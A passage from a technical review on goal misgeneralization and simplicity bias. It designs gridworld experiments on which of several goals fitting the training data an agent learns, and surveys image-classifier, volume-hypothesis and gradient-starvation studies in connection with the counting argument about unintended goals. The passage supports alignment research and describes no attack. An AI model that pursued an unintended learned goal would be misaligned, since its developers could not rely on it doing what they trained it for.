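or 4.6 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 79 percent. With 10 seeds the standard error would be 14.5 points. More test rooms would not make up for fewer seeds. A thousand rooms measure one agent's preference to within about 1.5 points, but they reveal nothing about what the next seed would produce.

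The hypothetical result, in which 70 of 100 agents go for red, can be compared with two predictions. If complexity made no difference, and nothing else favored either goal, about 50 agents would go for red. If each extra bit halved a goal's probability, "red" would be 2⁶ = 64 times as likely as "striped and small", and about 98 agents would go for red. The result is four standard errors above 50 but far below 98. It supports a preference for the shorter goal, but a weaker one than the second prediction, because odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a difference of only about 1.2 bits and the descriptions differ by 6.

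A hundred seeds are often too few to reveal a rare outcome. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 512 maze agents that differed only in their seeds and found one competent agent with a strong preference that none of the others shared. If an outcome occurs in one of every 512 agents, an experiment with 100 seeds has about an 82 percent chance of missing it.

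### Controls

The most basic control is to train separate networks on each goal alone, with data that fit no other candidate. If no network can learn "striped and small", a preference for "red" in the main experiment shows only that the networks could not learn the alternative. Warstadt and colleagues trained their models on each feature separately and excluded those that failed from the comparison. They also dropped a planned task about antonyms because only one of their models could learn it.

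In these single-goal runs, the experimenter should put exactly one correct object in each room. If the objects were random, half would be red but only a quarter would be both striped and small. An agent exploring at random would then find rewards about twice as often under the goal "red" and would probably learn that goal faster, which the experimenter could wrongly attribute to the goal's simplicity.

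Salience is harder to control. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its *availability*, their name for salience. They built artificial data from two hidden features and varied each feature's availability in two ways. They multiplied its signal, or they passed it through layers of a random network, which makes the feature harder to recover. Even when both features were 90 percent reliable, the networks preferred the one with the stronger signal. The rule has the same form for both features, so a difference in description complexity cannot explain the choice. In pictures, enlarging the object that carried a feature had a similar effect.

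Experimenters can overlook differences in how visible the objects are to the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek reran a maze experiment in which agents had learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. An apparent preference for color over shape could therefore have been a preference for objects the agent could see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects to remove this difference in visibility.

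Because it is hard to be certain that the features are equally salient, the experimenter should also swap them between the goals. In the invented gridworld, a second group of agents would have "striped" as the short goal and "red and small" as the long one, and a third group would have "small" as the short goal and "red and striped" as the long one. If every group favors the short goal, its shorter description probably matters. If every group favors whichever goal includes "red", the agents are responding to color rather than to the length of the description.

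Even then, a one-condition goal differs from a two-condition goal in both its length and the number of properties the agent has to check. Another comparison could hold the number of properties constant by using "striped and small", which is 10 bits long, and "either striped or small, but not both", which is 22 bits long in the same language. This comparison would need a new set of training rooms on which the two goals agree, and a further cue to make that agreement possible.

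A preference may also be specific to one architecture. Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks were relatively unbiased between more and less available features, that a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, and that deeper networks were more biased. An experiment on only one kind of network cannot show whether its result holds for neural networks in general.

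The length of training can also affect the result. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese that was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top left region and took the cheese if it could on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. A test during the middle stage would have found an agent whose goal seemed to be the corner. These training data were not ambiguous, but the same problem could arise with data that are. Fixing the amount of training in advance prevents experimenters from stopping when their preferred answer appears, and testing saved copies from earlier in training shows whether the answer changes. Carlsmith suggests studying how "slack",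 meaning how little pressure training puts on a model to get the maximum reward, affects goal misgeneralization. Longer training is one way to reduce slack.

Layout can matter too, because an agent that tends to turn left can appear to pursue whatever is on the left. To check for such effects, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared how well a language model navigated text grids before and after they reflected, rotated or transposed each grid or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference.

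Finally, the experimenter should publish the test rooms, the ranking of goals and the pass mark for capability before training starts. The pass mark is easy to overlook, but it determines which agents are excluded. Suppose 12 of 100 agents fail the capability check, and 62 of the remaining 88 go for red, which is again 70 percent. If the longer goal takes longer to learn, most of the 12 may be agents that would have learned it with more training. Counting all 12 as not going for red gives 62 percent, and counting them all as going for red gives 74 percent. Reporting both figures shows how much the exclusions could change the result.

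### Results that are hard to read

If 100 agents go for red in 70 percent of the rooms on average, there are at least two possible explanations. Seventy agents may always go for red while thirty never do, in which case chance events in training decide the goal and each agent ends up with a definite one. Or every agent may go for red in 70 percent of the rooms, in which case training reliably produces a mixture. The experimenter should therefore plot every agent separately.

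An agent that sometimes chooses the red object and sometimes the striped, small one may be choosing whichever is closer. To test this, the experimenter can vary the distances and measure how many extra steps the agent will take to reach one object instead of the other. An agent with a single goal should cross the whole room to reach the object that matches it, even when the other object is closer.

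The agent may also have learned an objective that nobody listed. Leaving aside the round and square variants, the invented gridworld has eight kinds of object, of which four never appear in training. A condition can include or exclude each of these four, so 2⁴ = 16 different conditions fit the training data. Five of them are:

| Condition | Bits | Blue, striped, small | Red, striped, large | Red, plain, small | Red, plain, large |
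|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Striped and small | 10 | yes | no | no | no |
| Red and striped | 10 | no | yes | no | no |
| Red, or both striped and small | 16 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| At least two of red, striped and small | 28 | yes | yes | yes | no |

An agent with the goal "red and striped" would go to the red object whenever it is striped, so the experimenter might count it as following "red". Rooms with a single unfamiliar object help distinguish the two goals, because the agent either touches the object or leaves it alone.

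In less controlled data, nobody can list all the candidates. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the answer. None of the three fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on pictures where the cues agreed, so the researchers suspected a cue that nobody had labeled. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to find a yellow line. Some of the agents then seemed to prefer shape to color, because they chose a green line over a yellow gem. Much of this preference came from the image format, which stores yellow as a mixture of red and green. Agents that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel tended to go for green objects.

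A network may classify each new case by matching it to the most similar training example, without following a rule. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes a test for this behavior. The test withholds one combination of two features and compares how a network classifies it after different kinds of training. One score measures which feature the network tends to use, and another measures how far it relies on similarity to training examples.

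The invented gridworld allows a similar check. The correct object in training was red, striped and small. A blue, striped, small object shares two of these properties. A red object also shares two if it is either plain or large, but only one if it is both. An agent that chooses the object most similar to the training object should split about evenly between red and blue when the red object lacks one property, and choose blue when it lacks two. An agent that follows "red" should choose the red object in all these rooms, and one that follows "striped and small" should always choose the blue object.

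*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a candidate goal by how much it helps to predict an agent's behavior. In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal "get the cheese" has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, so the experimenter also has to check whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. If every candidate goal scores near zero, none of them explains the agent's choices.

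Brown and Young tested whether their agents' preferences were consistent. For each agent, they fitted a score for each object to some of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each withheld pair. The predictions were right for 89.73 percent of the withheld pairs. They would have failed if the preferences had been circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

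*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because a measure of it only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. This objection counts against claims that an agent really has a goal, but less against comparing how well two conditions, fixed in advance, predict the same agent's choices.

An agent can also touch one object on its way to another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek estimated how often this happens by making one of two objects invisible. Their agents still stepped on it first in about 20 percent of episodes, so they treated a score of 80 percent as a full preference. If accidents are equally common in both directions, and q is the share of episodes in which the agent aims for object A, the share p in which it reaches A first is

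p = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), so q = (p − 0.2) / 0.6.

An observed share of 65 percent then means that the agent aimed for A 75 percent of the time. In a small maze, reaching an object is also poor evidence of competence, because random agents usually reached one eventually. They took 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for trained agents, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek used episode length to measure capability.

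### What a network's internals could add

Researchers often cannot tell from behavior alone whether an agent has a different goal or is mistaken about the world. An agent that goes to a blue object may have the goal "striped and small", or it may have the goal "red" and have misread the color. A *probe*, a small model trained to read a property from a network's internal activity, could help separate these cases. Arghal and colleagues used probes on their language model and recovered a coarse map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that look wrong on the real grid may be reasonable given the model's internal map.

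Probes could also show which properties an agent represented when it learned its goal. If a probe can read pattern and size from an agent that goes for red, the agent represents both properties but does not act on them. If the probe cannot, the agent may never have learned to track them. A powerful probe can mislead, because it may compute "striped and small" from two properties that the network never combines.

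A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information, so the experimenter also has to change the internal activity and see whether behavior changes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such a test on an agent whose activity seemed to contain plans. Adding the probes' learned directions to that activity changed the agent's internal plan and its later behavior as expected. The researchers used randomly initialized probes as a baseline. In the invented gridworld, the experimenter could change an agent's internal record of an object's color but not of its pattern or size. If the agent then turned toward a blue object that it now registered as red, that would be further evidence that color guides its choice.

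## Which rule do image classifiers choose when several fit equally well?

Many of the experiments closest to this report's question used image classifiers, because it is easy to build ambiguous training sets from pictures. These experiments test the simplicity assumption for rules, not for goals that an agent pursues over time. The best-known date from 2019 to 2023 and used networks that are small by current standards.

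### A consistent order of preference

Scimeca and colleagues used dSprites, a set of computer-drawn images that each show one simple shape on a black background. The set contains every combination of shape, size, orientation and position, and the researchers added four colors, for a total of about 2.9 million images. In their training set, color, shape, size and orientation had three values each, and each predicted the label perfectly. Position varied at random. They trained a plain feedforward network, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer (which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate), each from ten random starting points.

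All three kinds of network followed color almost 100 percent of the time. In the feedforward network and the transformer, the other cues scored one in three, the level for an ignored cue. ResNet20 also relied somewhat on size, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little between starting points. None of the ten runs was an exception, but the true exception rate could still be as high as about 26 percent (at 95 percent confidence). When the researchers stopped color from predicting the label, size became the preferred cue and the rest of the ranking stayed the same.

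On the photographs of faces, no cue dominated as strongly, but all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, and least on age. Scimeca and colleagues warn that a classifier could learn to sort people by ethnicity without anyone intending it.

A year earlier, Hermann and Lampinen had found a similar ranking with different images and networks in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). Their images combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors. They trained networks on data in which two of these features predicted the label perfectly, then used a linear decoder to read each feature from each network's internal activity. Color was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. The less readable of the two predictive features was sometimes harder to read than it had been before training.

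The ranking was the same in untrained networks, where color was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. So the order in which these networks favor features partly reflects how the architecture processes them before any learning. Decoding shows what a network represents, which may differ from what it uses to classify images. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which builds on these experiments, gives several reasons unrelated to usefulness why a feature might be strongly represented.

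### How much of parameter space does each rule occupy?

According to Byrnes's version of the counting argument, networks learn simple rules because more parameter settings implement them. Scimeca and colleagues looked for signs of this in ResNet20. They first trained networks to follow each cue, using data in which only that cue predicted the label, because networks trained on the ambiguous data almost never follow some of the cues.

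They then shifted each network's parameters by a random amount, retrained it on the ambiguous data, and recorded how large the shift had to be before the network stopped following its original cue. Networks that followed color returned to color even after large shifts. The others moved toward color, some after smaller shifts than others. The table compares this tolerance with the complexity estimates described earlier.

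| Cue | Parameters needed to learn it | Preference rank | Tolerance rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The complexity estimates match the order of preference exactly, but with only four cues this is modest evidence. The tolerance ranking differs from the order of preference by swapping size and shape. This ranking also isn't independent of the preference, because the retraining step uses the same procedure that favors color.

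Another measurement depends less on retraining. The researchers connected a color-following network to an orientation-following one by a curve through parameter space, chosen so that every network along it still fit the ambiguous data. Almost all the networks along the curve followed color, and the switch to orientation came close to the orientation end. For faces, the curve from ethnicity to gender also had a longer ethnicity segment. We would expect this if color solutions were more abundant, but lengths along a few curves are weak evidence about volumes in a space with many thousands of dimensions.

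Solutions that used the preferred cues also tended to lie in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters barely increase the error. On dSprites, the error rose fastest around the orientation solutions. The face images fit this pattern less well, because the gender solutions lay in the steepest regions even though the networks preferred gender to age. Solutions that follow color seem to be unusually common on dSprites, but the evidence that abundance explains the rest of the ranking is weaker.

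### Making the rule harder while the input stays equally visible

Neither ranking shows that the networks prefer short rules, because the rules that use the dSprites cues are all the same length. The cues differ in the complexity of their detectors and in salience. Color is more salient than orientation because changing it alters every pixel of the object, while rotating the object mostly alters pixels near its edge. Color also needs a simpler detector. A network can identify it by adding up the red, green and blue values over the whole image, wherever the object is, but no such sum reveals the orientation. Color therefore ranks first in both detector simplicity and salience, so the experiment does not show which of the two matters.

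Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, came closer to separating them. They measured a rule's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces in its decision boundary. In one of their datasets, each input is a list of 50 numbers, each of which is enough to determine the label. The first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates the classes. Each of the other 49 falls into one of five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating the classes takes four cuts. The researchers then applied a random rotation to the lists, which mixes all 50 original numbers into each number the network receives, so the network can't find the number with the simple rule just by its position.

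To find out which input numbers a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of them across examples so that they no longer matched the labels. They then scored how well the network's outputs still separated the classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the number that separates the classes with a single cut, but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the others, which also barely changed the network's confidence. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave the same result, and a fully connected network still ignored the harder numbers when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the harder rules, which divide a number's range into five bands, because they reached 100 percent accuracy with those rules when trained without the single-cut number.

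The networks could also have combined the rules. A classifier that averaged the predictions from all 50 numbers would have been much harder to fool with small changes to the input, but training did not produce one. For a network with one hidden layer and a simplified version of the data, Shah and colleagues proved that training puts nearly all the weight on the number that separates the classes with a single cut. Their proof holds even when the gap between the classes is much narrower on that number than on the harder one, so the result does not depend on that number having the stronger signal.

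This is strong evidence for a simplicity bias if simplicity means few straight pieces, but weaker evidence if it means a short program. Another of their datasets has one five-band number and many seven-band ones, and networks trained on it relied only on the five-band number. If the bands are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, the 14-character Python expressions `round(x*2.5)%2` and `round(x*3.5)%2` separate the classes for five and seven bands respectively. The networks therefore firmly preferred the rule with fewer, wider bands, even though the two rules are equally long as programs.

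Another result fits the program-length reading even less well. Shah and colleagues added noise to the single-cut number so that it predicted the label only 95 percent of the time, while the seven-band numbers predicted the label perfectly. The networks still relied on the single-cut number. They reached about 95 percent accuracy on new examples but between 98 and almost 100 percent on the training examples, so they had apparently memorized many of the exceptions.

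Memorizing exceptions lengthens the description of the training labels. The noisy number gives no information about the label in a tenth of the examples, and recording each of those labels takes one bit. With 10,000 training examples, that would be about 1,000 bits, whereas the seven-band expression is only 11 characters (88 bits) longer than `x>0`. A learner that looked for the shortest complete description of the training labels would therefore have used the bands. The networks behaved more as if they had learned the easiest rule first and then memorized the exceptions.

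Hermann and Lampinen found the same kind of trade-off using 32-bit inputs. Sixteen bits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other sixteen carried a hard one that depends on "exclusive or". When the hard feature matched the label 90 percent of the time, their five-layer networks favored the easy feature even though it matched only 80 percent of the time. Both features had the same number of bits, so the difference lies in how the bits have to be combined.

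The researchers could reliably decode the hard feature only from networks that were using it. In networks that followed the easy feature, a decoder could read individual bits of both features with about 80 percent accuracy, but not the combination of bits that defines the hard one, so these networks had not learned the hard rule and then ignored it. As with parity and majority, a language with a built-in "exclusive or" can describe the hard rule in few symbols, so the result supports a preference for linear rules more clearly than a preference for short ones.

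In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) trained fully connected networks on images with two cues, either of which was enough to identify the class. They drew each cue with exactly 27 black or white pixels to equalize one part of salience. One cue was a scatter of dots, spread evenly or concentrated in the center or a corner. The other was three small symbols, and the number of plus signs and crosses among them gave the class. Networks trained on both cues scored 96 percent on images with only the dots and 33 percent, which is chance, on images with only the symbols. Networks trained on the symbols alone reached 100 percent.

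The dots were easier to detect than the symbols, although both cues had the same number of pixels. A fully connected network has to learn what a plus sign looks like at every position separately, but it can classify the dots by where they cluster. Training took about 95 passes through the data for the dots and 849 for the symbols. Wolnitza and Dellen define complexity by this training time, so their result shows a preference for cues that are quick to learn. When they made the dots misleading in 23 percent of the training images, networks with 100 hidden units began to use both cues, and scored 85 percent on the symbols alone.

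### Changing visibility while the rule stays the same

Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square. Each object's color predicted the label, and the researchers changed only the objects' sizes. The network relied more on the color of the larger object, and when that object had four times the area of the other, it did so even if that color predicted the label less reliably.

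They also derived how reliability and signal strength trade off in an idealized network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Let a be the strength of a feature's signal and μ the distance of each class's average from the midpoint, so that a larger μ means a more reliable feature. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

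a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

A feature that is right 90 percent of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85 percent of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. By this formula, the network favors the less reliable feature once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the threshold for a real network may be quite different.

The effect also appears in more natural pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to classify birds against backgrounds of land or water, where the type of bird almost perfectly predicted the label. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings fell much further than it would have for a statistically optimal classifier. Accuracy partly recovered when they enlarged the birds, covered patches of the background or removed its color, although none of these changes makes "classify by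 the bird" a shorter rule.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether networks prefer color itself. They drew four colored circles, three shapes and three textures on black backgrounds. They trained a ResNet-18 on classes that each combined two of these features, then tested it on new combinations in which each feature indicated a different class. The network preferred features with more pixels, and when the researchers swapped the pixel counts of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed. After accounting for pixel count, they found no strong preference for color, shape or texture.

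This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks chose color on dSprites because a color detector is simpler. Scimeca and colleagues estimated that learning shape took almost 15 times as many parameters as learning color, so if that difference drove the choice, some preference for color should have remained. An important difference, though, is that Wolff and Wolff put color and shape on separate objects that they could resize independently, while in dSprites a single object has both. Wolff and Wolff also used one architecture and five training runs per dataset.

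Other evidence suggests that color carries an unusually strong signal in common test images. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) examined handwritten digits that were mostly red in one class and mostly green in the other. The two directions of greatest variation in the raw pixel values largely captured color rather than the digit's identity. A network that learns the largest sources of variation first will therefore learn color early, even if it has no preference for short rules.

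Salience is hard to measure independently of the labels. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability to a network rose with its correlation with the label. Researchers may therefore have to measure a feature's availability again for each training set.

The same confounding affects an image experiment by Shah and colleagues, who placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing every zero with a car and every one with a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet50, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet, relied entirely on the digit, although GoogLeNet could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy from the photographs alone. The digit rule probably needs a simpler boundary, but a digit is also a high-contrast figure on an empty background that looks much the same from one image to the next.

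Of these experiments, only those on lists of numbers and bits vary the rule while keeping the features it uses about equally visible. Marty and colleagues do something similar with images by varying how many watermark patterns a network has to memorize while keeping the watermark in the same column of pixels. The dSprites and digit-and-photograph results are compatible with a preference for simple rules, but differences in how visible the features are could also explain both.

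### How fixed is the preference?

Several later studies tested whether a different network or training history would change which rule is learned. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, repeated the digit-and-photograph experiment with ten classes. Ordinary ReLU networks again relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then replaced ReLU with an activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input) optimized to make networks use the photograph. With this one change, networks trained on the same ambiguous data used the photograph much more.

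Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias comes from how the architecture matches the data and is not an inevitable effect of SGD. But they found the new activation function using examples in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the network's design already contained information about which rule to learn. And with enough training, even the modified networks came to rely mainly on the digit. Standard networks thus made the same default choice in a recent repetition, but that choice is specific to a family of architectures rather than common to all neural networks.

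In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on the digit-and-photograph task in successive rounds, using a constrained form of gradient descent. Networks from later rounds contained substantially more information about the photographs than those from early rounds. In a separate test of how well features carried over to new data, combining networks trained this way gave no apparent improvement over combining ordinarily trained ones.

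In experiments from 2019, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, appeared to classify objects by texture where people use shape, but much of this apparent preference came from the test images. These images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Wolff and Wolff pointed out that the texture covered the whole picture while the shape filled only part of it. When they covered the texture outside the object, the share of shape-based choices by a trained ResNet-50 rose from 21 to 66 percent. When they also halved the size of the object, the share for the same network rose to 88 percent.

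Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided conflicts between cues by suppressing one kind of cue at a time and measuring how much performance fell. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The ranking also varied by field, with networks for medical images relying more on color and those for satellite and aerial images relying more on texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) likewise measures a network's sensitivity to shape and to texture separately from its preference between them, since a network can use both. These networks were trained on natural data, where the cues are not equally predictive, so the results do not contradict the dSprites ranking, but they are evidence against treating any one visual property as the simple one in every setting.

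Measures that ignore individual cues have become more common. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier methods depended on carefully controlled datasets, while newer ones estimate how nonlinear a network's whole input-output function is. Researchers can apply the newer measures to ordinary photographs, but they can't tell from the result which of two competing rules a network has learned.

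In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training history by laying a faint texture over photographs of ten kinds of object and varying how often the texture matched the object. When it always matched, two convolutional networks trained from scratch followed the texture in 100 percent of the cases where texture and object conflicted. When it matched only at the chance rate of 10 percent, they followed it in about 7 percent. Architecture also affected the choice in a related experiment on textured digits with a perfectly predictive texture, where a small convolutional network followed the texture in 90 percent of conflicts and a small attention-based network in 40 percent.

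Park and colleagues then continued training on images in which the texture was highly predictive. Networks first trained on images with uninformative textures followed the texture in 83 percent of conflicts after a single pass through the new data. After 48 passes, every network followed it in all conflicts, whatever its earlier training. But before this further training, the networks that started with uninformative textures had identified the object correctly in only about 30 percent of conflicts, so following the texture offered a large gain in accuracy. A network that already classified the objects almost perfectly would have gained much less.

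## Why would training favor the simpler rule, and when does more data reverse the choice?

There are three main explanations for why a network learns one rule when several fit its training data. Simple rules may correspond to more settings of the network's parameters, so training is more likely to end at one of them. The network may learn one rule first, after which its errors are too small for it to learn another. Or training may work like a search for the shortest description of the labels, in which a complex rule has to save more bits than are needed to describe it. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about the effect of changing the loss function, the order of training or the amount of data.

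### Volume: how many parameter settings give each rule

Byrnes's version of the counting argument depends on how many parameter settings produce each goal. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated something close to this. Let P(f) be the probability that a network computes the function f when someone draws its parameters at random. One can think of P(f) as the volume of parameter space that f occupies. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply an upper bound from algorithmic information theory:

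P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is a computable estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The bound applies only if the map from parameters to functions has a short description and many parameter settings give the same function. The claim is that if a network is biased, it will be biased toward simple functions. The bound does not prove that this bias exists, because a map that gave every function the same tiny probability would also satisfy it. The probability of a particular simple function can also be far below the bound, although functions that turn up in random draws of the parameters usually lie close to it. So we cannot tell from the bound alone which of two given rules is more likely.

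Valle Pérez and colleagues tested for this bias in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions from seven bits to one, and the network can express almost all of them. In their largest run, they drew ten billion sets of parameters and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, whereas if all functions were equally likely, that many draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), so the most common one accounted for about 1.1 percent of all draws. Extended to the rarest functions, this formula implies that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

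All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. A function's probability also varied with the size of its smallest Boolean expression and with two measures related to sensitivity. These measures correlate with one another, so the experiment does not show which kind of simplicity matters.

A network can appear to prefer simple functions merely because it tends to give every input the same answer, since a truth table that is nearly all zeros compresses well. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (Pointing, 2024) separates the two tendencies with rules such as "repeat the last bit", whose truth table, 0101…, compresses well but contains as many ones as zeros. Some of the study's quantum networks, which process data with quantum circuits, appeared to favor simple functions on the Lempel-Ziv test but generalized badly on such rules. Pointing contrasts them with ordinary deep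 networks, which have a real bias toward low complexity.

### Does gradient descent follow the volumes?

Large networks are trained by gradient descent, not by drawing parameters at random until a set fits the data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the term *volume hypothesis* for the idea that, apart from the loss, relative volumes are the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces. If this is right, networks should learn two competing rules in proportion to the rules' volumes. The number of ambiguous examples should make no difference, because they fit both rules.

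In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the comparison on the task of telling even handwritten digits from odd ones, with 10,000 training images. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions fit the training set. They trained a fully connected network a million times from different starting points, stopping each run as soon as it made no training errors. They then drew a million functions that fit the same training data from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates a very wide network with random parameters.

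The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7 percent of the trained networks and 99.96 percent of the random draws. A few dozen of these functions made up 90 percent of each sample. The probabilities that the two methods gave a function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, with convolutional and recurrent networks and several variants of SGD. They conclude that most of the inductive bias is present before training, and that SGD and its settings have smaller effects.

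A factor of ten matters little across a range of thirty orders of magnitude, but it matters a lot when two goals compete closely. In the invented gridworld, 70 of 100 agents went for the red object. A forecast with odds ten times too low would have predicted 19 agents, and one with odds ten times too high would have predicted 96. The volume hypothesis can therefore explain why training avoids almost all of the functions that fit the data, even if it is not precise enough to predict which of two simple rules will win. The functions in this study also differed mostly in how they labeled a few difficult images, whereas competing goals may disagree on every separating test.

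Other evidence is mixed. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains why volumes can differ so much. If one solution tolerates changes twice as large as another does in each of N parameters, it occupies 2ᴺ times the volume. The paper also cites measurements of networks trained on deliberately wrong labels, much like the badly generalizing networks in Belrose and Pope's essay, whose solutions occupied significantly smaller volumes than ordinary ones. But *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the hypothesis fails for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, when the network is wide compared with its depth. There, most solutions that fit the data generalize badly, and finding the good ones requires gradient descent.

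The volume hypothesis is also often stated as the claim that solutions that *generalize* occupy most of the volume. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats this as a consequence of simplicity bias, since it holds when the target function is simple. If developers intend a complex goal, the large volumes of simple functions make the network less likely to learn it.

### How strong does the bias have to be?

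Even when a simple function is far more likely than any single complex one, complex functions can be more likely as a group because there are more of them. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability instead falls a little more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.1K), so functions 100 bits more complex are together about a thousand times as likely.

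Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested whether this balance matters by weakening the bias. They used ten-layer networks on the seven-bit task, with tanh activations in place of ReLU. With tanh, larger initial random weights make complex functions more common. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks that started from small weights did well when the target was simple, and the function they found most often was usually a little simpler than the target. Networks that started from large weights did much worse, and usually found functions more complex than the target. These networks were still strongly biased toward simple functions, with the simplest about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but there were too many complex functions for this bias to overcome.

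The result is more compatible with the counting argument than Belrose and Pope's addition example suggests. An experiment with two listed goals compares the probabilities of two individual functions. Training could clearly favor "red" over "striped and small" and still tend to produce complex goals overall, if enough complex goals fit the data. This is another reason to look for goals that the experimenters didn't list.

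Mingard and colleagues also worked out how the outcome should change with more data. If a function gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of inputs, it fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. Averaged over training sets of size m, its probability after training is therefore roughly proportional to

P(f) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The first factor depends on the architecture and the second on the data. When the researchers grouped functions by complexity, the product of the two factors predicted fairly well which complexities SGD would find, for three targets and several amounts of data. On an ambiguous training set, ε is zero for every competing rule, so only the first factor matters.

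### Speed: the first rule leaves nothing to correct

A network may also favor a rule because it learns that rule first. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* to describe a network learning rare features slowly because common ones have already reduced its errors. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength.

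The effect comes from cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the network output a score s, whose sign is its answer and whose size is its confidence. The loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−ys)), and during training the example pushes the score in the right direction with a force of

1 / (1 + e^(ys)).

The force is 0.5 at a score of zero and 0.0067, about 75 times weaker, at a score of 5 in the right direction. The force is the same whichever feature produced the score, so the network learns almost nothing about shape from an example it already classifies confidently by color.

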